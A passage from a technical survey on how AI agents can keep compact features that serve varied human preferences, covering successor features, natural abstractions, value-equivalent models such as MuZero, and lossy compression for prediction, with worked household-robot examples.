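Longer lists of features have drawbacks too. Di Ventura and colleagues used a grid of four rooms with 104 cells, small enough that they could calculate every source of error. As the number of features grew, universal successor features could express more rewards, but the learned predictions of the feature totals became less accurate. Forward-backward representations also reduced one kind of error but increased another. Total error stayed similar across the methods.

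### Gaps in the data and changes in the house

All these methods assume that the recordings cover what the new task requires. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, removed every leftward move from a set of recordings and asked agents to reach two goals. Standard forward-backward agents reached neither, because they overestimated the value of moves they had never seen. A version that lowered its estimates for unseen actions reached both, so the recordings contained enough information. In another test, the standard agents predicted higher values as the data became scarcer and poorer, even though they performed badly. Reward-free exploration can fill such gaps when the agent is allowed to explore.

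The methods also assume the environment stays the same. Successor features and forward-backward representations store the long-run results of acting, which depend on the environment's dynamics. If someone moves the sofa, a robot with a step-by-step model can update the few steps near the sofa and plan again, but a robot with stored totals may have to relearn every total whose route passes the sofa. Jeen tested agents on simulated bodies whose mass and damping differed from those in training, and gave the agents memory so they could infer the change from recent experience.

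Hidden information also causes problems. When Jeen added noise to the states that the backward network used, the agent misidentified the task. Noise in the forward network's input made the agent misidentify its own situation.

### Preferences that are not sums of rewards

Some people want things that no sum of rewards can express. Suppose an absent homeowner wants the robot to switch on a light in one of two rooms each evening, as unpredictably as possible, so that the house looks occupied. If lighting one room earns a higher reward, the best policy is to light that room every time. If both earn the same, every policy is optimal, including lighting the same room forever, so no reward makes an even mix the only optimal policy.

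*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-action example like this to show that forward-backward representations can miss the best policy. The paper's fix is to add a bonus for randomness, or entropy, during training. In the light-switching case, an agent that maximises reward plus entropy picks each room with a probability proportional to the exponential of that room's reward. Equal rewards give an even mix, and a reward 0.85 higher for one room gives a 70–30 split. Training with different rewards can therefore teach the agent every mix.

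The repaired method covers any utility that is a smooth function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. Bagatella and colleagues prove that, if training is exact, some z gives a policy as close to optimal as desired. Their proof does not provide a way to find that z. In a simple test environment, they drew 1,024 candidates, predicted the visits each would produce and kept the best.

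The soft method averaged 0.89 over seven kinds of task, compared with 0.68 for the standard method using the same kind of model to predict visits. Both scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards. When the goal was to spread visits and actions as evenly as possible, the soft method scored 0.90 and the standard method 0.37. On tasks with a constraint, the soft method averaged 0.65, though its scores varied greatly between training runs, and the standard method scored zero.

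This extra range requires a less compact representation. Bagatella and colleagues acknowledge that z would need infinitely many numbers to recover every random policy, so a practical agent recovers only some of these policies.

### Three numbers for every goal in the plane

For some families of goals, an exact and very short list of features exists even when the agent can't see the full state. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) describes an agent that must choose between two actions, each of which leaves an object somewhere on a flat surface. The loss is the squared distance from the object to a goal g, which can be anywhere on the surface.

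Expanding the squares, as with the even powers of an error, shows that the expected loss of the first action minus that of the second is

κ − 2(g₁·d₁ + g₂·d₂).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the two actions' average final positions, and κ is the difference between their average squared distances from a fixed origin. These three numbers identify the better action for every goal, however complicated the hidden state is.

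Suppose one push leaves a trolley at (1, 0) or (3, 0) with equal probability, and another always leaves it at (2, 1). For a goal at (2, 0.2), the second push is better, with an expected loss of 0.64 compared with 1.04 for the first. A robot that compared only average positions would choose the first push, because its average is 0.2 from the goal. Here κ = 0, d₁ = 0 and d₂ = −1, so the formula gives the correct difference in expected loss, 0.4.

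Meng and colleagues prove that no shorter list can give all these differences as weighted sums if the situations and goals are varied enough. A representation that only has to identify the better action might be smaller.

They tested the three numbers in a simulation with a hidden orientation, using 1,536 histories of observations and 25 goals. Choices based on the three numbers matched those of a full calculation over the possible orientations in all 38,400 cases. Choices based on average positions alone differed in 0.61% of cases. In half of the cases, the observations left two orientations possible. The best action depended on the orientation in only 27% of those cases, and in the rest, learning the orientation would not have changed the decision.

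Learning the three numbers from data was less reliable. On partly masked radar images, choosing with the learned numbers led to an average loss 0.031 above the best possible, compared with 0.045 for a method that ignored the image. Using average positions alone gave 0.033, a difference too small to show which was better. With the mask shifted to the left and new goals, the learned numbers did worse than the average positions, at 0.085 against 0.065.

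The result also depends on squared distance. Someone who cares only whether the trolley ends up within ten centimetres of a mark needs the probability that it does, and the three numbers do not determine that probability.

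## The case for features supplied by the world itself

Squared distances, convex losses and weighted sums of rewards all shorten the list of features by limiting what people can want. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis instead relies on a limit in the world. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he proposes that most details of any part of the world have no predictable effect far away, and that a small summary captures whatever effect remains. He calls these summaries abstractions, and hypothesizes that people already think in terms of them and that many other kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones.

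### How detail washes out

A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle. Wentworth summarizes balls bouncing around a sealed box without losing energy by the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box. Everything else soon becomes unpredictable, because small errors grow. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, he estimated that each collision between billiard balls roughly doubles the uncertainty about their direction. If uncertainty about position grows at the same rate, a nanometre of uncertainty becomes about a metre after thirty collisions.

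Noise has a similar effect on information that travels through many steps. Suppose people pass a yes-or-no message down a line, and each gets it wrong 1% of the time. The message is still right 91% of the time after 10 people, but only 57% after 100, and after 500 it is no better than a coin toss. Wentworth's "telephone theorem" covers chains like this, and *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives a formal proof. If each layer depends only on the one before, information about the first layer can never increase along the chain, so it must level off. In the long run, only quantities that pass from layer to layer unchanged can carry the remaining information.

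The household assistant's morning and evening are far apart in this sense. By evening the air in the kitchen has mixed many times over, so a record of the morning's draughts doesn't help with anyone's request, even that of someone who cares where a particular speck of dust will be at eight o'clock, because the draughts no longer predict that. The assistant still has to keep the full posterior over the evening's outcomes, as Wentworth's theorem about memory requires. But if the hypothesis is right, that posterior depends on a fairly small number of lasting facts, so a compact set of features could serve nearly everyone, whatever form their utilities take.

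### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a precise version of the idea. A latent is a variable that an agent uses in its model without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. It is a natural latent over several parts of the world if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation means that the parts are independent once the latent is known.
- Redundancy means that each part on its own is enough to determine the latent.

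For widely separated regions of a gas at equilibrium, the temperature approximately meets both conditions. We can estimate it from any one region, and once we know it, the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in another.

Suppose an agent sees one part of the world and people care only about the other. An exact natural latent is sufficient for all of them, whatever their utilities, because it contains all the information the first part gives about the second. It is also minimal, because the second part determines the latent too, so different values of the latent lead to different posteriors over the second part.

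Two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin are independent given the coin's bias, and either batch is enough to estimate that bias to within about 0.016. To predict the second batch, an agent that has seen the first needs to remember only how many heads it contained. The agent can use that number to serve people who bet on the second batch's total, its seventeenth flip or its longest run of heads. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the number carries about 3.9 bits of information about the second batch, whereas recording the first batch in full takes 1,000 bits.

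The bias is only approximately natural, because 1,000 flips don't determine it exactly. A rounded bias is easier to recover from one batch but leaves some of the connection between the batches unexplained.

| What the latent records | Bits of it still uncertain after one batch | Bits the batches still share, given the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the bias is above 0.5 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| The bias in steps of 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
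| The bias in steps of 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Flipping the coin more often does not remove this trade-off. If each batch had a hundred times as many flips, steps a tenth as wide would give about the same errors, although the batches would share more information in total.

### Translation between two agents

Natural latents also bear on whether different minds will share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. According to the theorem, Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

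With two parts and exact conditions, the proof that a natural latent is enough is short:

1. By redundancy, Alice can compute her latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. Bob makes the same predictions, so they always agree in his model too.
2. Once Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are independent as well.
3. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
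4. So for each value of Bob's latent, Alice's latent has just one possible value.

Conversely, Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, because nothing about X₁ is left to vary once he knows it. He may also use X₂. For Alice's latent to follow from Bob's in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each determine Alice's latent.

The theorem's conditions need only hold approximately. If the parts still share up to m bits of information given Bob's latent, and each part leaves up to r bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Bob's latent is the coin's exact bias and Alice's is the side that came up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that side, so the theorem guarantees that the bias leaves no more than about 0.12 bits, and it actually leaves about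 0.04.

The theorem does not guarantee full agreement between an agent and the people it serves. Bob's latent must contain Alice's, but it may also contain much else that Bob cares about. The theorem also assumes that Bob's latent explains the whole connection between the two parts, and a person's everyday concepts may not do that.

### When different utilities favour the same memory

*Natural Abstraction: Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures* (2023) starts from utilities instead of latents. An agent sees the state of the world, stores one of a limited number of messages, and later acts on the message alone. The question is when different utilities favour the same way of sorting states into messages.

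If utilities can depend on states and actions in any way, they hardly ever agree on the best way to sort states into groups. Every way of sorting the states is the best with that number of groups for some utility. By Blackwell's theorem, no way of sorting them into four groups is better for every utility than another way of sorting them into four. Limiting utilities to a system that the agent partly observes helps a little, but they still disagree unless the memory can hold everything relevant about that system.

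People with different preferences can agree on what to remember when different actions can lead to the same outcomes. One example works like a storeroom that holds everything anyone could ask for and has two doors. Each morning the first door gets one of four codes and the second gets one of five, all equally likely. The robot sees both codes and has one attempt at one door in the evening, but the first door jams 1% of the time. If the robot's memory can hold only one of four messages, it should remember the first code and succeed 99% of the time, because using four messages for the second code would give it only 80%. If its memory can hold one of five messages, it should remember the second code and always succeed. Everyone agrees on what the robot should remember in each case, but the two memories share no information.

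A slightly larger memory can therefore require entirely different features. In another example, one memory is best for every utility when four messages are allowed. With five to thirteen messages, the best memory depends on the utility, and with fourteen, one memory is again best for all. But in this example the best larger memories all keep the four-way distinction and add to it, and the extra detail is worth little.

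*Natural Abstraction* also compares memories when every outcome is equally likely to be the one people want. In that case, a memory that makes more outcomes attainable is better on average. A majority vote among utilities does not give a consistent ranking, because under most utilities one memory can be better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first.

These examples prove that a world can make all utilities agree, but each world was built to do so. The model also has no notion of distance, so it can't be used to test Wentworth's reason for expecting agreement in the real world. And it assumes that an agent must hold a summary in memory to use it. Wentworth's counterexample is the DNA of a tree species, since a person can understand that a shared sequence explains why the trees resemble one another without knowing the sequence.

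### Cutting the world into parts

Both mediation and redundancy depend on which parts we compare. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles that are either both on the left of a line or both on the right. Each particle's position shows which side they are on, so the side is redundant information. But we could equally describe the pair by its centre and the distance between the particles. Then only the centre shows which side they are on, so nothing is redundant any more.

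Relabelling each part separately does no harm, because the amount of information two parts share doesn't depend on the units or coordinates used within each. Variables that mix the parts do cause problems. Wentworth replied that there is strong reason to divide the world in one particular way, since physical influences travel through space and an agent's senses don't blend distant patches. Jenner was not convinced, because a centre of mass blends many distant particles and is still reasonable to track. Wentworth's short summary of the hypothesis also leaves room for choice, since he claims only that we can pick parts of the world whose summaries are small.

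Someone also has to decide what distance counts as far away. A gear's speed matters to a person standing next to it but, as Chan and colleagues point out, is irrelevant to anyone in another galaxy. Direction matters too. In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan described a house with one antenna that broadcasts *The Simpsons* and another that broadcasts the residents' heart rates, and Wentworth agreed that different information survives in each direction. An agent that serves people needs the information that reaches the things they care about, so it has to know roughly where and when those things are.

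### Parts with no natural latent

Suppose the lights in two rooms are each on half the time and match on 90% of evenings. Every combination of on and off sometimes occurs, so the only quantity you can always determine from either light alone is a constant. A constant can't explain why the lights usually match, so no exact natural latent exists.

Approximate latents also do badly. If the latent is the state of the first light, mediation holds exactly, but the second light leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about a latent that contains only one bit. If the latent is a constant, the lights still share 0.53 bits of information.

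Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when the parts are independent given some quantity that can be computed exactly from each part alone. They accept that this condition often fails, and expect the interesting cases to be approximate. How often good approximations exist depends on the physical world. In 2021 Wentworth planned to find out by simulating realistic systems in detail and checking whether only a little information reaches distant parts. Two years later, Chan and colleagues found it worrying that no major experiment had followed.

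### Details that last

Somebody may care about exactly the detail that washes out. This objection fails for details that nobody can predict, as it did for the speck of dust, but it has more force for details that stay where they are.

Two hundred books on a shelf stay in the same order from morning to evening unless someone moves them. That order can be determined from the shelf at either time, so it belongs to the natural latent between the two times. Recording an arbitrary order takes about 1,245 bits. Wentworth notes that a solid object such as a water bottle needs only about six numbers for its position and orientation, plus a few for the lid. That is far fewer than tracking its atoms would require, but a house with a thousand movable objects still needs about six thousand numbers.

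The agent could shorten the list by keeping only information that appears in many places, which is how Chan and colleagues describe the abstractions in Wentworth's theory. It would then keep the temperature of the house but not the order of the books, so it would fail a librarian who wanted the books put back after a child had pulled them down. The world removes microscopic detail for nearly everyone, but far more detail lasts than most people will ever ask about.

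### Concepts that depend on the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds share concepts, it is almost always because the minds are alike. An agent with a black-and-white camera, for example, will not form a concept of blue. Different goals can also lead to different concepts. In one thought experiment, two agents can flip the pixels of a six-by-six grid between black and white, and both must use short programs. One earns points for a black top half and a white bottom half, and the other for a black central square and a white rim. The first probably ends up with a concept of "top half" and the second with "central square".

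Wentworth replied that differences in the senses matter less as agents become more capable. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they learned to detect them and now have concepts for both. He accepted that it would count against the hypothesis if agents with different goals failed to converge, provided that the goals reward general-purpose abilities and the agents acquire them. Narrower agents would use various subsets of the same natural abstractions. He thought an agent could avoid these abstractions altogether only by using vastly more computation or data.

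The grid is a weak test of this claim, because each agent has only one goal and no information washes out, since every pixel keeps its colour until an agent flips it. An agent that might receive either goal would need both distinctions, and one that might have to produce any picture would need to treat all 36 pixels separately. Wentworth's reply also has a weakness, because he says that full generality requires the ability to use nearly all natural abstractions. Without an independent measure of generality, the claim that general agents share these abstractions is nearly true by definition.

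Children provide some evidence that people share concepts before they share words. As Wentworth points out, a child can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples, although there are astronomically many ways to sort pictures into two groups. The child must already favour a few of these groupings. But children have similar eyes and brains, so this doesn't show that a very different mind would favour the same groupings.

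### What the theorems leave out

Chan and colleagues think it plausible that many minds share abstractions, but they argue that the theorems available in 2023 provided little support for this. None of the theorems showed that learning or evolution would lead agents to use natural abstractions, or that the surviving information has few dimensions. The theorems also did not divide redundant information into separate concepts. A gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, and so is any weighted sum of the two, but people have concepts only for speed and temperature, not for the weighted sums.

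Chan and colleagues also object that information theory ignores how hard a representation is to read, which is why an encrypted posterior could count as a perfectly good memory. Wentworth agreed, and conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited" when he called the claim about small summaries basically proven.

Another criticism was that the telephone theorem describes infinite distances, while people use concepts at ordinary ones. The 2025 theorem largely fixes this, since it applies to two nearby parts and allows for errors. Reading the representation is still a problem, because the theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's but not that anyone could compute that function in a reasonable time.

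### Convergence from shared pressures

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weaker claim, based on an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to swim fast and efficiently. The similarity also depends on both having a backbone. Squid hunt in the same water but have no backbone, and they look quite different. Minds might likewise share concepts when they learn from similar surroundings under similar pressures, and stop sharing them when the pressures change.

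The main example comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels photographs of apples as people would, but a change that people barely notice can make it label an apple a toaster with high confidence. Researchers trained other classifiers to label the same picture consistently at several resolutions. The changes that fool these classifiers make sense to people. For example, the change that gets an elephant labeled a dinosaur turns the elephant green and adds spikes. The pictures contained similar information about elephants in both cases, so the difference came from how the classifiers had to use it.

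On this view, natural latents are one of several sources of shared concepts, and they don't determine which concepts a particular learner will use. A commenter on the proposal replied that almost every learner faces the pressures that matter most, which are to predict well and to save time and memory. If so, the two hypotheses make similar predictions about basic concepts such as solid objects. They differ more over concepts that reflect human senses and habits. For those concepts, agreement in familiar cases is weaker evidence of agreement elsewhere.

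If the weaker hypothesis is true, a household assistant would still share enough features with people to choose between ordinary actions in ordinary rooms. But *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* notes that optimising a picture to look as apple-like as possible to a classifier makes it less like what people call an apple. Similarly, an assistant that searched millions of arrangements of a room for the one it rated tidiest might find one that no person would call tidy.

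## The case that values decide which features to keep

An agent that assumes nobody will ask for the order of two hundred books can forget it and save about 1,245 bits. According to the last of the four answers, every useful compression depends on an assumption like this, so a designer who chooses which features to keep also chooses whose preferences the model can serve.

### What a compression assumes

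If an agent merges two observations with different posteriors, the betting argument implies that some possible person needs it to distinguish them. The agent is therefore either assuming it will never serve such a person or accepting that it will serve them badly.

A designer who chooses features without thinking about anyone's values still favours some people over others. For example, keeping whatever accounts for 99% of the variation in a camera image might discard a gas flame a few pixels wide, which matters to anyone who cares whether the stove is on.

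The compact lists that work for convex losses or for weighted sums of shared features depend on the same kind of assumption, though a more explicit one. They work for everyone whose preferences have the required form, but may fail for anyone else.

The argument shows that compression depends on values, but not that real people's values differ enough for this to matter. There may be no one who needs the distinction, or anyone who does may lose very little without it.

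### Models that agree on values

Some reinforcement-learning researchers accept the conclusion and build on it. They decide what a model is for and let it ignore everything else. Many planning methods repeat a step called the Bellman update, which takes a policy and a function v that gives each state a provisional value. The updated value of a state s is the expected value of

r(s, a) + γ·v(s′),

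where the policy chooses the action a and the model gives the probabilities of the next state s′. Repeating the update leads to the policy's true value, whatever v the planner starts from.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model.

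If the planner already knows the rewards, a model only has to give the right average of each function v over the next states. The functions therefore determine which statistics the model must get right after every action in every state. Adding a weighted sum of these functions creates no new requirement.

Suppose there are 100 states and 2 actions, so the model has 200 rows of 100 probabilities. Two policies are enough, one for each action, because every other policy mixes them state by state. Each independent function removes one free number from every row. Ten functions leave up to 90 numbers free in each row, and many different models are acceptable. By the refinement lemma, a larger family can only shrink the set of acceptable models. With 100 independent functions, only the true model remains.

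Grimm and colleagues tested the idea by limiting how complex a model could be. They fitted some models to the observed transitions, as is usual, and others to a chosen set of value functions, then planned with each. The models fitted to values generally led to better policies, especially under the tightest limits. A small model trained to predict everything uses part of its capacity on details that no plan will use.

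Learning indiscriminately can also hurt an agent during exploration. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (Xu, 2026) separates what an agent must remember in order to plan from what is worth learning, which the analyst chooses to suit the decision. Xu then constructs problems in which GP-UCB, a popular exploration rule, does far worse than necessary. The rule adds a bonus for uncertainty, and many nearly worthless options inflate that bonus so much that the agent keeps trying them. In one such problem, ignoring constants, the best method's total loss after a million choices is about 63,000, while GP-UCB's is about a million.

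### A model that suits one person and fails another

A model can support good planning without giving the right average for every function. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) require only that the model correctly predict the total value of each policy in a chosen set. Even if the set includes every policy, many models can qualify, and planning with any of them gives a policy that is optimal in the real environment. The model can predict anything about a feature that never affects value.

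This guarantee holds for one fixed reward. Suppose a robot must carry a parcel from the garden to the kitchen. Crossing the carpet takes one step and leaves mud on it, while the side path takes two and leaves none. A person in a hurry gives a reward of 10 for the delivery. With γ = 0.9, crossing the carpet is worth 10 and taking the path 9. The task ends with the delivery, so a model can merge "delivered, carpet clean" with "delivered, carpet muddy" and still predict the value of every policy exactly.

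The carpet's owner gives a reward of 10 for a delivery that leaves the carpet clean and 6 for one that leaves it muddy. Crossing is now worth 6, and the path is still worth 9. But the merged model has only one "delivered" state, so it must give both outcomes the same reward. Whatever number between 6 and 10 it uses, crossing looks better because the reward arrives a step sooner, so the robot crosses the carpet and gets 6 instead of 9.

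The stricter 2020 definition would have revealed the problem if its set of functions had included one that equals 1 when the carpet is muddy and 0 otherwise. The 2021 definition leaves out that function because it is not the value function of any policy under the hurried person's reward.

### MuZero's learned model

DeepMind's MuZero applied this approach at scale. It reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi and set records on Atari video games while learning its own model of how each game works. One network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a latent state. Another predicts the reward and the next latent state after each action, and a third predicts the value of a latent state and the best moves from it.

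MuZero is trained to predict rewards, values and moves, but its transitions have no explicit target, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training loss also reduces an upper bound on its errors in predicting the values of policies.

The latent states can therefore stop matching the game while the values stay accurate. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero with an extra network that redraws the board or screen from the latent state. In the board game Gomoku, where five stones in a row win, MuZero's search sometimes continued past the end of the game. The redrawn boards became blurry, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten more moves. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) had found that the latent states MuZero predicts lie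 in a different region from those it computes from real observations, even when both should describe the same moment.

The values are less reliable for unfamiliar behaviour. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) studied 80 trained agents on a pole-balancing task, a simulated moon landing and the Atari game Breakout. The less likely an agent was to take a sequence of actions, the worse its model predicted the rewards that would follow. The researchers also ran a search through the model without the usual guidance towards moves the agent already favoured. This search failed completely in the moon landing and Breakout. The researchers conclude that the guidance both saves time and keeps the search where the model is accurate.

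All of this happened with the reward unchanged, but a new person's reward may call for behaviour the agent has seldom tried. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested this with a simulated robot arm in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks and then gave them new tasks with different rewards. The table shows success rates.

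| Agent | 10 tasks: practised | New | 45 tasks: practised | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 85.2% | 6.8% | 55.9% | 10.8% |
| MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 77.2% | 17.7% |
| MuZero that also redraws images | 97.8% | 25.0% | 74.9% | 18.5% |

MuZero's success fell by more than two-thirds, as we would expect from the muddy carpet example. But training it to redraw whole images did not help, so a lack of detail in the model can't be the whole explanation. Anand and colleagues suggest several other causes, including that the training data came from the practised tasks and that the agent had to discover what each new reward was before it could pursue it.

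An earlier experiment suggests that values can shape a model by affecting where the agent goes and what it sees, even when the model learns to predict more than values. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) used Dreamer, an agent whose model learns to predict what it will observe. Dreamer gathered its data while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forward, and later did no better than random behaviour at running backward or flipping. An agent that had explored without any task did well at all of these tasks.

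### How many goals reveal the dynamics

Evidence also suggests that a few goals can teach an agent nearly everything about its environment. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) ask when an agent's value estimates determine the environment's true dynamics. Their agents pursue ordinary rewards rather than the elaborate sequences of sub-goals that Richens and colleagues used.

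If each action has only one possible outcome and there are finitely many states, a single reward is almost always enough to identify the state an action leads to from the action's value, because under a typical reward no two states have the same value. A maze with one goal is an exception, because all places equally far from the goal have the same value.

When outcomes are random, the agent generally needs as many goals as there are states. It needs far fewer if each action can lead to only a few states. A robot that can reach at most five neighbouring cells in one step needs nine typical goals, however large the house is. Letcher and colleagues prove that in some environments with four or more states, a single reward leaves the dynamics undetermined, even given the values of every policy at every discount rate.

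Their agents did better than the theory guaranteed. They trained a simulated two-jointed arm on just four goals, each a target position for its fingertip. The arm's value estimates were rough, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the model they extracted from those estimates had an error of only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were close to optimal on three new goals, including one to reach a certain velocity. In a hill-climbing car task, agents trained on position goals contained almost the same model as agents trained on velocity goals.

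These results weaken the claim that an agent learns only the variables used to compute its training rewards. The arm's position depends on its velocity, so an agent can't predict one well without the other. Letcher and colleagues suggest that training on a few goals teaches an agent about all the variables that depend on one another. But mud on the carpet has no effect on whether the parcel arrives, so an agent trained only on deliveries has no reason to represent it. The systems were also small and fully visible, and the researchers have not tested the method on very large environments.

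### Predicting value and choosing actions

Even a designer who knows the values can keep the wrong features. A robot in a corridor may have to reach a point one metre to its left or one metre to its right. The distance to the goal is enough to predict how long the trip will take, and so how much it is worth, but it doesn't help the robot decide which way to go.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses an example like this to distinguish two properties of a goal summary. A summary is value-sufficient if, together with the present state, it determines the best attainable value. It is action-sufficient if it preserves everything about the goal that bears on the best action. The distance is value-sufficient, but if both directions are equally likely, it leaves one bit of uncertainty about the action. The direction alone is action-sufficient, though it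 doesn't determine the value.

Action-sufficiency is the only kind of sufficiency that matters for serving people. Hyeon and colleagues confirmed this in a small grid world where they could calculate both action-sufficiency and value-sufficiency exactly. Across many summaries of the goal, success depended much more on how much information was missing about the action than on how much was missing about the value.

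They then tested a robot arm that moves cubes. A planner proposes a nearby subgoal and passes a summary of it to a controller, which moves the arm. The table shows how often the arm succeeded with each of four kinds of summary.

| What the planner passes on | Two cubes | Three cubes |
|---|---|---|
| The complete subgoal | 27% | 23% |
| A compressed copy, trained to reconstruct the goal | 35% | 24% |
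| Features trained to predict value | 26% | 16% |
| Features trained to predict actions | 42% | 41% |

With four cubes, the robot succeeded 1% of the time using value features and 28% using action features. It did almost as poorly with the complete subgoal as with the wrong features. Keeping everything is safe in theory, but here it meant the planner had to predict irrelevant details along with the ones that mattered.

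### Compression for every task that ignores certain changes

A designer who doesn't know what people will want may still know some things they won't care about. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, build a theory of compression on this kind of knowledge. The designer lists transformations, such as slightly brightening a photograph, that should not change the answer to any future question. Inputs that these transformations turn into one another form a group.

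The number of bits needed to serve every such question is

H(M) − δ,

where M is the label of the input's group, H(M) is the average number of bits it takes to record that label, and δ is the extra log loss, in bits, that the designer will tolerate on any question. The reasoning for δ = 0 is short. "Which group is this?" is itself a question that the transformations don't affect, so the representation has to answer it. Anyone who knows the group can answer every other such question as well as someone who saw the original.

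For 1,000 fair coin flips whose order nobody cares about, M is the number of heads, which takes about 6 bits to record.

Dubois and colleagues compressed photographs using CLIP, a network that had learned to match 400 million images with their captions. Because this training treats an image and its caption as equivalent, it discards whatever the caption would not mention. They added a stage that compresses CLIP's features into fewer bits, and trained classifiers on the result. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the average image went from about 1.5 million bits as a JPEG to 1,350 bits, which is 1,104 times smaller. The classifiers were right 76.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for a model that used the original images.

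The savings on seven other datasets ranged from 7 to 150 times. Compressing CLIP's features lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on ImageNet but by 3.6 points on images of biological tissue, the largest drop of the eight datasets. Dubois and colleagues checked that images with different labels never received the same code, so the codes still contained the needed information in principle. This check offers little reassurance, because with more than a thousand bits available, two images would seldom share a code anyway.

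### Where the value judgement enters

The theory gives the number of bits a list of transformations saves, but the designer has to write the list. Dubois and colleagues compressed images of handwritten digits with three lists. Each list discarded more than the one before, but none changed which digit an image showed. The images took 185, 79 and 5.7 bits. The shortest code is excellent for someone who wants to read the digits, but it is nearly useless if they want to know who wrote them.

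Sometimes the designer saves exactly as many bits as someone else loses. Suppose the list includes mirror reversal, as is common for photographs. If every picture is as likely as its mirror image, this saves one bit per picture. A homeowner who has lost a left glove then asks whether the glove in the robot's photograph of the hall is a left or a right. The compressed record doesn't distinguish the two, so the homeowner can only guess at even odds, and their log loss rises by one bit.

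Dubois and colleagues warn that compressing images based on captions may make it impossible to mark which parts of an image belong to which object. "A cup on a table" is a good caption, but a robot that has to pick up the cup needs to know where its edge is. They suggest keeping an original copy in case people's needs change, which protects everyone but gives up the storage that compressing that copy would save.

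### Indifference that everyone shares

A choice can depend on values without favouring anyone. If nobody cares about the random flicker of a camera's sensor, and it predicts nothing anyone cares about, an agent that ignores it is relying on a value judgement that everyone shares. A designer could restrict the list to transformations that everyone is indifferent to in this way. The agent could then serve people without learning which of them it was serving, although it would still depend on what people in general don't care about. It could discard more if people shared more of their indifference.

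It is hard to turn shared indifference into a list of transformations, because changes that nobody minds can add up to one that somebody does. Under the theory, two images belong to the same group whenever any chain of permitted changes connects them. Nobody minds if a photograph is 1% darker, but after 300 such steps it has about 5% of its original brightness, and someone looking for a black cat will mind. The designer can instead divide brightness into narrow bands and merge only the images within each band. This takes more bits, but it keeps the harm to anyone small.

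A detail nobody cares about can also suddenly start to matter. Nobody usually cares which way a doormat is lying, but after a burglary its position may show which door the thief used. Before dropping a detail, a designer therefore has to ask whether anyone wants it for its own sake and whether anyone might later need it as evidence.

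## How widely human preferences vary

The four answers differ on how varied the family of human preferences is and on whether ordinary training gives an agent features that serve it. Researchers can partly measure the variety. A short list of features can serve nearly everyone if people mostly want the same few things in different proportions, but the list keeps growing if each new person brings a new concern.

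### Different weights and different features

As with successor features, a robot that tracks total floor cleanliness and total noise can serve two homeowners who weigh them differently. A third homeowner has asthma and cares about fumes from the cleaning fluid. No weighting of cleanliness and noise can express that preference, so the robot must have tracked fumes from the start to serve this homeowner too.

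The number of features a population needs is the rank of a table of rewards with a row for each person and a column for each outcome. The rank is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce every row in the table. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a few rows are enough. If ten thousand people differ only over floor and noise, the rank is two. Adding the homeowner with asthma, who cares about fumes, raises it to three, and adding any number of others who care about fumes doesn't raise it further.

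Ignoring a feature amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so with a long enough list of features, every disagreement becomes one about weights. But *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) points out that expressing every reward would take infinitely many functions, and any finite list leaves some out. The choice of features therefore strongly affects which rewards a robot can learn.

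### When a utility is a sum of attributes

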